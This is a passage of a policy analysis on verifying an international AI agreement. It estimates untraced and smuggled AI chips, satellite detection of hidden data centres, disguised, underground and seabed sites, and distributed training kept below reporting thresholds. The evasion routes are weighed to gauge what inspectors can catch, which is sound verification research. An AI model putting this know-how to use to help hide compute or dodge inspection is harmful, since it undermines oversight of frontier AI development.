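Converting chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) can also mislead. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, so it has much less arithmetic power than Nvidia's best chips but plenty of memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and they come to only 224,000 H100e. Yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained AI models. Inspectors would do better to count each type of chip separately and use H100e only for the summary.

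Access to company records would remove many of these errors. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, whereas Epoch AI has to infer the number. The records would be much less help in determining what happened to the chips after the first sale.

### What a 1% error could hide

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If that rate has continued, capacity has risen from 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 60 million in early December 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. A more cautious calculation applies that rate to sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, which gives a total stock of nearly 50 million by the same date.

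A 1% accounting error is therefore 500,000 to 600,000 H100e, at or above the top of MIRI's range. Plan A's untraced 1.5% would be 900,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, 600,000 H100e would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 24 days.

The same 1% was only 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so a count with the same percentage error gives less assurance as the stock grows. To rule out 20,000 hidden H100e, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in two years, inspectors would now have to account for the world's chips to within about 0.03%. No public estimate is close to that accurate. Serial numbers might make that accuracy possible for new chips, but probably not for the tens of millions already sold.

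### Chips smuggled into China

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. The trade that evades this rule is the best-studied example of chips going missing after their first sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

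Epoch AI approached the number from two sides. On the export side, it collected twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, ranging from a student with six chips to about 80,000 chips in a case involving the server maker Supermicro. Together they came to roughly 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then turned the cases into an estimate in three steps:

1. It reduced the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, assuming that about 80% of what was reported was accurate.
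2. It made separate reductions for chips that might have left their legitimate buyer without reaching China. In the Supermicro case, for example, the indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers but says explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived.
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which its median was 25%.

Without the second step, this would give 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000 H100e. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each assumption from a range, and got a median of 530,000.

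On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, who handled anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of chips a year. If 75 sellers each handled 1,600 chips, that would be 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total in this example to nearly 150,000. Its full calculation for 2024 and 2025 gave a median of 700,000 H100e. It then averaged the results from the Chinese and export sides, giving more weight to the export side.

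The agreement between the two sides is encouraging, but they are not independent because five of the cases contribute evidence to both. The share of smuggling that is detected is also close to guesswork. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and used a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators have confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

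Epoch AI was building on older work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, produced the first widely used estimate. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the figures to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to H100e, with these medians and 90% intervals:

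| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's medians are higher mainly because it assumed that smugglers were moving more powerful chips.

Some evidence since April suggests that fewer chips are unaccounted for, and some suggests more. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all the chips in the case of the importer Megaspeed. That case was the second-largest and made up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e. But he also relays an allegation that a single intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China.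 That would be more chips than in all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined, although some may be the same chips.

China would not necessarily hide smuggled chips if it joined an AI agreement. Selling them is legal inside China, and many are presumably used for ordinary commercial work. China could declare them, and an amnesty for past smuggling would make this easier.

The inspector would struggle to judge whether the declaration was complete. If China declared only its 1.12 million legally acquired H100e, nobody would believe it. If it also declared 660,000 smuggled H100e, the declaration would match the best outside estimate. But the number smuggled could be as high as 1.6 million, so up to 940,000 H100e could still be undeclared.

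### Traces in trade and purchasing records

Customs and purchasing records can narrow that range, though they identify very few of the individual chips traded. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched such records and reported in September that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were sold as part of larger contracts, by suppliers without the usual credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

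C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. At $25,000 a chip, the price in two of Epoch AI's cases, the 50 shipments held about 540 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 physical chips, so C4ADS found roughly one in 860. Its work is more useful for showing inspectors which routes and buyers to examine than for measuring the total.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can arise innocently, for instance when goods travel through a third port and the two customs services record the route differently. They can also include ordinary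 servers.

Customs data also miss chips that are falsely labeled. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that a shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips the year before.

Inspectors can also compare server deliveries with the buyer's power supply. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. The comparison would have given an inspector immediate reason to ask questions.

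### Chips made in China

AI chips are hardest to account for where production is uncertain. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. Excluding smuggled chips, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Huawei's output is small by world standards. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put it at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total compute. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives 132,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025, against 2.96 million for Nvidia. But the absolute number is what matters to an inspector. At the Voronoi rate, Huawei would ship about 530,000 H100e in a year. If outsiders' estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, as is typical of Epoch AI's figures,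 the true number would be between 350,000 and 790,000. One year's production could therefore add several hundred thousand H100e to the uncertainty about China's stock.

Huawei's chip production is currently limited by how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, so an inspector who knew the memory supply might be able to calculate the maximum number of chips. This method will become less useful as China makes more of its own memory. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It also estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That is reassuring about commercial competition but less so for an inspector, because 11% of Nvidia's sales, even at the late-2025 rate, would be about 1.3 million H100e a year.

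Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips are infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex, and expect this to remain true for some years. The more immediate risk is that a known factory makes more than it reports. Inspectors would need access to Chinese plants to count wafers, memory and finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any plant where inspectors could not make these counts.

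### New chips and chips already sold

Tracking a new chip is mostly a matter of organisation. Inspectors record it at the factory, before anyone has had a chance to divert it, and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery until it is installed in a declared data centre. Someone could still smuggle the chip, for example during transport, but inspectors would notice when it failed to arrive.

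For chips already sold, inspectors have to use invoices, import records and interviews to reconstruct who has held each one. A chip may have passed from Nvidia to a server assembler, then to a distributor, a cloud company and a later buyer. If inspectors lose track of 1% of chips at each of these four handovers, they will fail to trace about 4%. That is 2.4 million of a stock of 60 million H100e, though most of the untraced chips are probably in honest use.

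Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips works, inspectors have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement begins. The start date matters a great deal because capacity is growing 3.3 times a year, which means about 70% of the world's compute is less than a year old. If tracking had begun in January 2026, inspectors would now have a complete record of most of the stock. If it begins today and growth continues, chips sold earlier would fall to 30% of total compute after one year and 9% after two, though their number would fall only as they wore out.

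### Registries and location checks

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections at the factories that make the chips. A registry, such as the one in the MIRI draft, can reveal missing chips if the manufacturer enters each chip at production, but if owners enter their own chips, it relies on their honesty like any other declaration.

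Inspectors can test a registry by sampling. They choose serial numbers at random and go to see whether the chips are where they should be. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is:

**chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 20,000 are missing from a list of 60 million, the sample has to be about 9,000 for the same chance, which is still practical. Honest errors in the list are a larger obstacle. If one entry in a thousand is wrong because of a typing mistake or an unreported repair, the sample will contain about nine errors and about three chips that are really missing, and inspectors will have to follow up on all of them.

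A location check can reduce travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret cryptographic key and returns it while the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it is nearer, because signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of that speed. A slow reply proves little, since an ordinary network fault could have caused it.

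Such a check could show that a chip registered in Singapore was not in northern China. It could not show which building the chip was in, so it would not distinguish a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city. It also could not show who was using the chip or for what. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, and on hardware or software that many older chips may lack.

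A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or disconnected. Inspectors can treat it as missing and visit its last registered address. Chips that left the legitimate supply chain before the registry existed may have no registered address, in which case inspectors would have to look for the data centre.

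## Whether a large hidden data centre can be found from outside

Someone who obtains AI chips without leaving a record still has to house, power and cool them. A site with 100,000 H100e would draw at least 100 megawatts. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in about five months. A site a tenth of that size would take four years but would be harder for an inspector to spot.

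### What a large site gives away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts recognise AI data centres in satellite images. They look for three features together:

- **Cooling equipment.** Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the machinery usually extends outside the building. It appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel units that stand in a row beside the building.
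- **A substation.** In the United States this is typically a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China a plain building often covers it, but the cables still come out.

A warehouse can have the same outline as a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests looking at the edges of the building, which is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas are visible there.

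A data centre is easier to notice while it is being built than once it is running. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and in that time builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof. Before the roof goes on, an observer may be able to tell from the foundations how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to show land clearing. Old images are also easier to get than new ones, so an inspector who suspects a finished building can look back at how it was built.

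A running data centre gives off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that its temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from space, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows activity in its cooling systems and substations. Heat can show that a building is busy, but not whether its computers are training AI. The Rockdale site, for example, belongs to a bitcoin-mining company.

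Network links reveal less. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that chips exchange updates during a training run, but this heavy traffic stays inside the cluster. External traffic, such as dataset downloads, is modest and intermittent.

A foreign observer can collect only some of this evidence without permission. Arms-control treaties call a state's own ways of watching others, such as satellites, "national technical means".

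| Evidence | What it can show | Does the observer need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and radar satellites | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | No |
| Thermal satellites | Whether a building gives off steady heat | No |
| Permits, company statements, news | Location, owner, planned capacity | No, where they are public |
| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior in finer detail | Yes, for access to airspace |
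| Electricity records | Large loads that never drop at night | Yes, from the utility |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Usually, because they must be close to the site |

Inspectors tend to need some cooperation from the suspected state to collect the signals most likely to distinguish a data centre from another busy industrial building. Without it, they depend heavily on what is visible from orbit.

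### What analysts find with public data

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had put its coverage at 15%. A small research group can evidently find a great deal using commercial images and public documents.

But the 46% figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites and usually starts from a lead such as a news story, a permit or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts found them by scanning the area for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio turned up others belonging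 to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

The Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes from two case studies that satellite images are good for following construction at known data centre sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. It studied only large sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

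In its first case, images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, contradicted the builder, Khazna. The company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by its announcement.

The second case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites could also have detected the extra turbines. A hidden site that avoids the public grid would need generators too, and large generators are conspicuous.

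### Reading Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's work on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much an outsider can infer about a large site in a country that publishes little. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size mainly from its cooling equipment. The calculation is:

**power available for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

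The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI's model estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. For a Google building in Nebraska with seven cooling towers, the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

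The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they counted four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running, and judged that three of the four were. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured "ghosts" on the fans, which indicate that the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records the campus from October 2023, when land clearing began. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later, and the third by August 2026.

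To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI needed information that satellites could not provide. It used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area, which gave an estimate of 170 megawatts in use. It also assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with its own chips about four months after making the sales. From this it estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

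An inspector who did not know which chips were inside would be much less certain of the site's compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's largest site uses newer Nvidia chips to fit 1,112,000 H100e into 946 megawatts. At that ratio, the 170 megawatts at Horinger would support about 200,000 H100e. A Chinese site full of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore hold two and a half times as much compute as an identical-looking Huawei site.

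The wide interval also limits how well satellites can check a declared site. If Huawei declared 81,000 H100e at Horinger and had another 50,000 in the same buildings, the estimate from space would not contradict the declaration, and someone would have to count the chips on site to find the excess.

Establishing who owns the chips is even harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e, but lists ByteDance only as "possibly" owning and using the chips. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found just two sites, including this one, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100e at a single site would therefore be among the largest AI data centres in the country, which would help an inspector somewhat.

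The rest of the Chinese industry is less well mapped. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts in total. A hidden 100-megawatt site would be about 0.4% of that, and a 10-megawatt site 0.04%, so nobody could detect either from national totals.

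### Why the search fails before other controls

Koopmanschap and Barten set out to find which part of an AI agreement would break down first if dangerous training needed less and less compute. They divide enforcement into three sub-problems:

1. **Preventing escape from the control regime.** Chips in monitored facilities must not break the rules.
2. **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition.** New chips must all go into monitored facilities.
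3. **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find existing chips that are outside those facilities.

With a lower compute threshold, more people could break the rules, so monitoring becomes more expensive but is still possible. Inspectors know where the monitored chips are and can check each one. If they are still unsure what the chips are doing, they can have the whole facility shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that older chips without built-in security may need outside measuring devices, and that nobody has shown these will work in every case.

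Controlling new chips also works fairly well, even if the eventual cluster is small. Secret chip factories are infeasible today, but could become practical if dangerous training needed only small numbers of chips or simpler ones. Even then, a factory would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail before control of new chips did.

The search has no such fallback. As the threshold falls, each site becomes less distinctive and the number of ordinary buildings that resemble it grows. Koopmanschap and Barten worked through four sizes:

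| Cluster | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but inspectors cannot fully rule it out |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
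| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e occurs because large cooling towers make financial sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e needs them but fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of any kind, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tall array beside such a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100e, the operator can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket. At 100 H100e, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

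The number of similar sites rises at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Both ranges are out of date and were probably too low. An inspector could conceivably visit every site above 10 megawatts, but could hardly visit every site above 0.1 megawatts.

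Progress on the other two sub-problems may be easier than better detection, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection. Their result still means that an agreement with a low threshold cannot rely on satellites for enforcement. A cluster at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e is far too small to see from space, so the draft depends almost entirely on chip records and human sources to find small clusters.

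### The test beneath the 10,000 figure

The claim that satellites can find a site of 10,000 H100e rests on one piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

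Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size, and the meaning of a perfect score depends on it. If a program finds all *n* sites in a test, the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at 95% confidence) is:

**highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

The true miss rate could be as high as 26% with 10 large sites, but at most 3% with 100.

The cut-off is also uncertain. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample apparently contained nothing between that and 10. Four failures are too few to show whether the classifier would have found a 5-megawatt site, or whether its performance gradually declines as sites get smaller, starting well above 10 megawatts.

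The false-alarm rate also matters in a national search. Suppose a country has 50,000 industrial buildings of a plausible size and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to check 500 false alarms to find perhaps one hidden site. They could do so using sharper images and trade records, but a 20% false-alarm rate would give them 10,000 to check.

A cut-off in megawatts also allows different amounts of compute, depending on the data centre's efficiency. Ten megawatts supports nearly 12,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. More efficient chips will raise both numbers, so more compute will fit below the same limit each year.

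The most important limitation is that nobody had tried to hide the sites in Clymer's sample. The test is reasonable evidence that a program can recognise a large data centre that looks like one, but almost no evidence that it can recognise one a government has disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the effect of concealment is under-investigated, and note that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort than one researcher's project allowed.

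### Disguised and underground sites

The most plausible hiding place for a large cluster is probably an ordinary industrial building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider this the easiest option they compare, because deliveries and staff movements at a factory attract no attention.

Heavy industry also shares some of a data centre's outward signs. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants all draw large amounts of power around the clock, as do bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 bitcoin mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. The electricity company would see a steady 100-megawatt load, but the load alone would not show that the site was running AI.

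Cooling equipment remains the best clue, but an analyst who searched only for rooftop cooling could miss a data centre that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

A government could also put undeclared AI chips in a data centre declared as ordinary cloud computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centres from others. The Horinger study suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, since Cottier and Bye could distinguish the north zone from the rest by its cooling. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so they need more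 cooling. If a building had far more cooling than its declared use requires, inspectors would have a good reason to ask for a visit.

Underground sites avoid most of these clues once they are running. Teague and colleagues think mines or excavated cavities would be much more practical than the seabed, since technicians could still reach the machines. Inspectors have the best chance of finding a site during excavation, because removing rock takes a long time and the rock has to be put somewhere. A finished site that uses a hundred megawatts must also release that much heat as warm air or warm water, even from underground.

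Intelligence services already have ways to detect underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes applying them to data centres. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans that cameras can't see. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a tool for confirming a suspicion because they have to be near the site, so an inspector would first need to narrow the search to a few locations. Six of the eight proposals they compared include satellite surveillance, and only one includes this kind of sensing.

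### Data centres on the seabed

Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial ones off Hainan. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100e.

Power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, including networking and other equipment, and submarine cables routinely carry a gigawatt or more. Seawater removes heat so well that cooling used only 3% of the power in an early Microsoft test. At 2 megawatts per capsule, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. That capsule power is optimistic, since no independently verified underwater capsule has reached 2 megawatts.

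Maintenance is the most severe obstacle. Large training runs break down often, and many repairs require someone to unplug a part, clean a fibre or replace a cable by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

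However, fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because dry nitrogen prevented corrosion and no staff were there to bump into anything. But those servers had no GPUs and were not training a large model together. Dry nitrogen also doesn't prevent faults in optical links, which are arguably the worst reliability problem in a training cluster. A state could install many spares and route around failures, but this would take a lot of money and time. Teague and colleagues conclude that such a site would make sense only for someone who valued secrecy above efficiency.

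Finding the cluster once it was running would be difficult. They considered three methods:

- **Heat.** In calm, enclosed water, the cluster would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C, which is more than natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the change was too small to notice.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the mains supply, so at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to hear it, which usually means inside the host country's territorial sea. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.
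- **Optical and radar images.** Neither works on an object 30 metres under water.

Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules need similar pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this project would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify one that has stopped doing so. Analysts already use this technique to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

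If a state laid the cable before an agreement began, inspectors would have missed their best chance to detect it. Repairs would give them another, because ships would have to keep returning to the same spot. An agreement could also provide for seabed microphones or regular surveys by underwater drones. A state that refused these would attract suspicion, though it might have ordinary military reasons for keeping foreign sensors away from its coast.

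Teague and colleagues made order-of-magnitude estimates, and their acoustic calculation alone could be off by 15 decibels in either direction. Their main conclusion does not depend on precise figures. Hiding a data centre on the seabed is possible in principle but much harder than using a disguised or underground site on land, so an inspector with limited resources should spend most of them on land.

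### What intelligence agencies might add

All of this evidence comes from people using public data and small budgets. A major intelligence agency can aim its own satellites, intercept communications and recruit people who know about a project. Human sources may be especially useful for finding disguised and underground sites, because a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs builders, electricians and engineers however well it is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may be able to find sites that open research cannot, and say that the smallest detectable site is hard to estimate from public information.

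Agencies have good reason not to publish their success rates, since a target could use them to adapt. Their own records would also be incomplete, because an agency does not know how many secret sites it has missed.

This uncertainty has a large effect on any estimate of detection probability. If two methods work independently, then:

**chance of detection = 1 − (chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses)**

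Suppose public methods have a 50% chance of finding a particular hidden site. If secret methods work independently of these and have a 10% chance, the combined chance is 55%. If they have a 90% chance, it is 95%. An outside analyst has no data for choosing between these figures. The methods are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that disguises a building carefully will probably be just as careful about whom it employs there. That would make the combined chance lower than these calculations give.

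## Whether training can be split among many small sites

Because satellites cannot find very small clusters, a covert project might spread its chips over hundreds of sites and train one model across them. Until recently, ordinary internet connections were too slow for this. Newer training methods need far less communication, but they waste some computing power, and every extra site gives inspectors another chance to find the project.

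### How separate sites train one model

In ordinary training, the chips average their updates to the model's weights after every batch of data. Each time, they exchange roughly as much data as the model itself contains, which only a data centre's internal network can handle quickly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

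Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to communicate much less often. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, works in rounds:

1. Every site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, 500 in the main experiment.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends the others only that difference.
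4. The sites average the differences and use the result to update the shared model. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which speeds up learning.
5. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

With eight sites, the method needed 500 times less communication than ordinary training on the same amount of data, and the resulting model predicted text slightly better. When the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, predictions were only 2.9% worse on the usual measure. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

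*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a later version of DiLoCo that exchanges the model in fragments, so the chips spend less time waiting.

### What splitting costs

A model with 160 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2.56 trillion bits. Sending that much data in each exchange between sites would take about seven hours at 100 megabits per second, or less than three minutes if the sites compressed their updates by a factor of 150.

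Memory requirements are harder to reduce, because each site has to hold the whole model and the working data for training it. The MIRI draft allows an unregistered cluster 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. A project can split one copy of a larger model among several sites, but those sites must then constantly exchange intermediate results.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, combined these costs in a simulator fitted to published experiments. It converts the work done at scattered sites into the amount of work a single cluster would need for the same training:

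**single-cluster equivalent = operations performed × efficiency**

Splitting training among sites reduces efficiency in several ways, and the losses compound. Having sites work alone between exchanges of updates typically wastes 2 to 10% of the compute, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data, because the average of two good sets of weights can be worse than either. In Rahman's scenarios, this leaves 15% to 90% of the compute useful.

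Limited memory at each site may also force the project to train a smaller model than a developer with that much compute would normally choose, on far more data than is ideal. The extra data still improves the model, but less than extra parameters would have.

In one of Rahman's scenarios, 34 sites with 16 chips each train a model for two years. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training across sites is only 37% efficient, so this is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. The model is also too small, so it performs only as well as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Splitting the training therefore wastes more than three-quarters of the project's compute.

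### Whether small sites could pass the compute thresholds

Rahman, who works at MIRI, asked what a well-funded developer could train in up to two years if no site exceeded the draft's reporting limit of 16 H100e. Rahman assumed that the sites had ordinary 100-megabit connections.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Well-planned run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (limit in the MIRI draft) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
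| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold for extra duties) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

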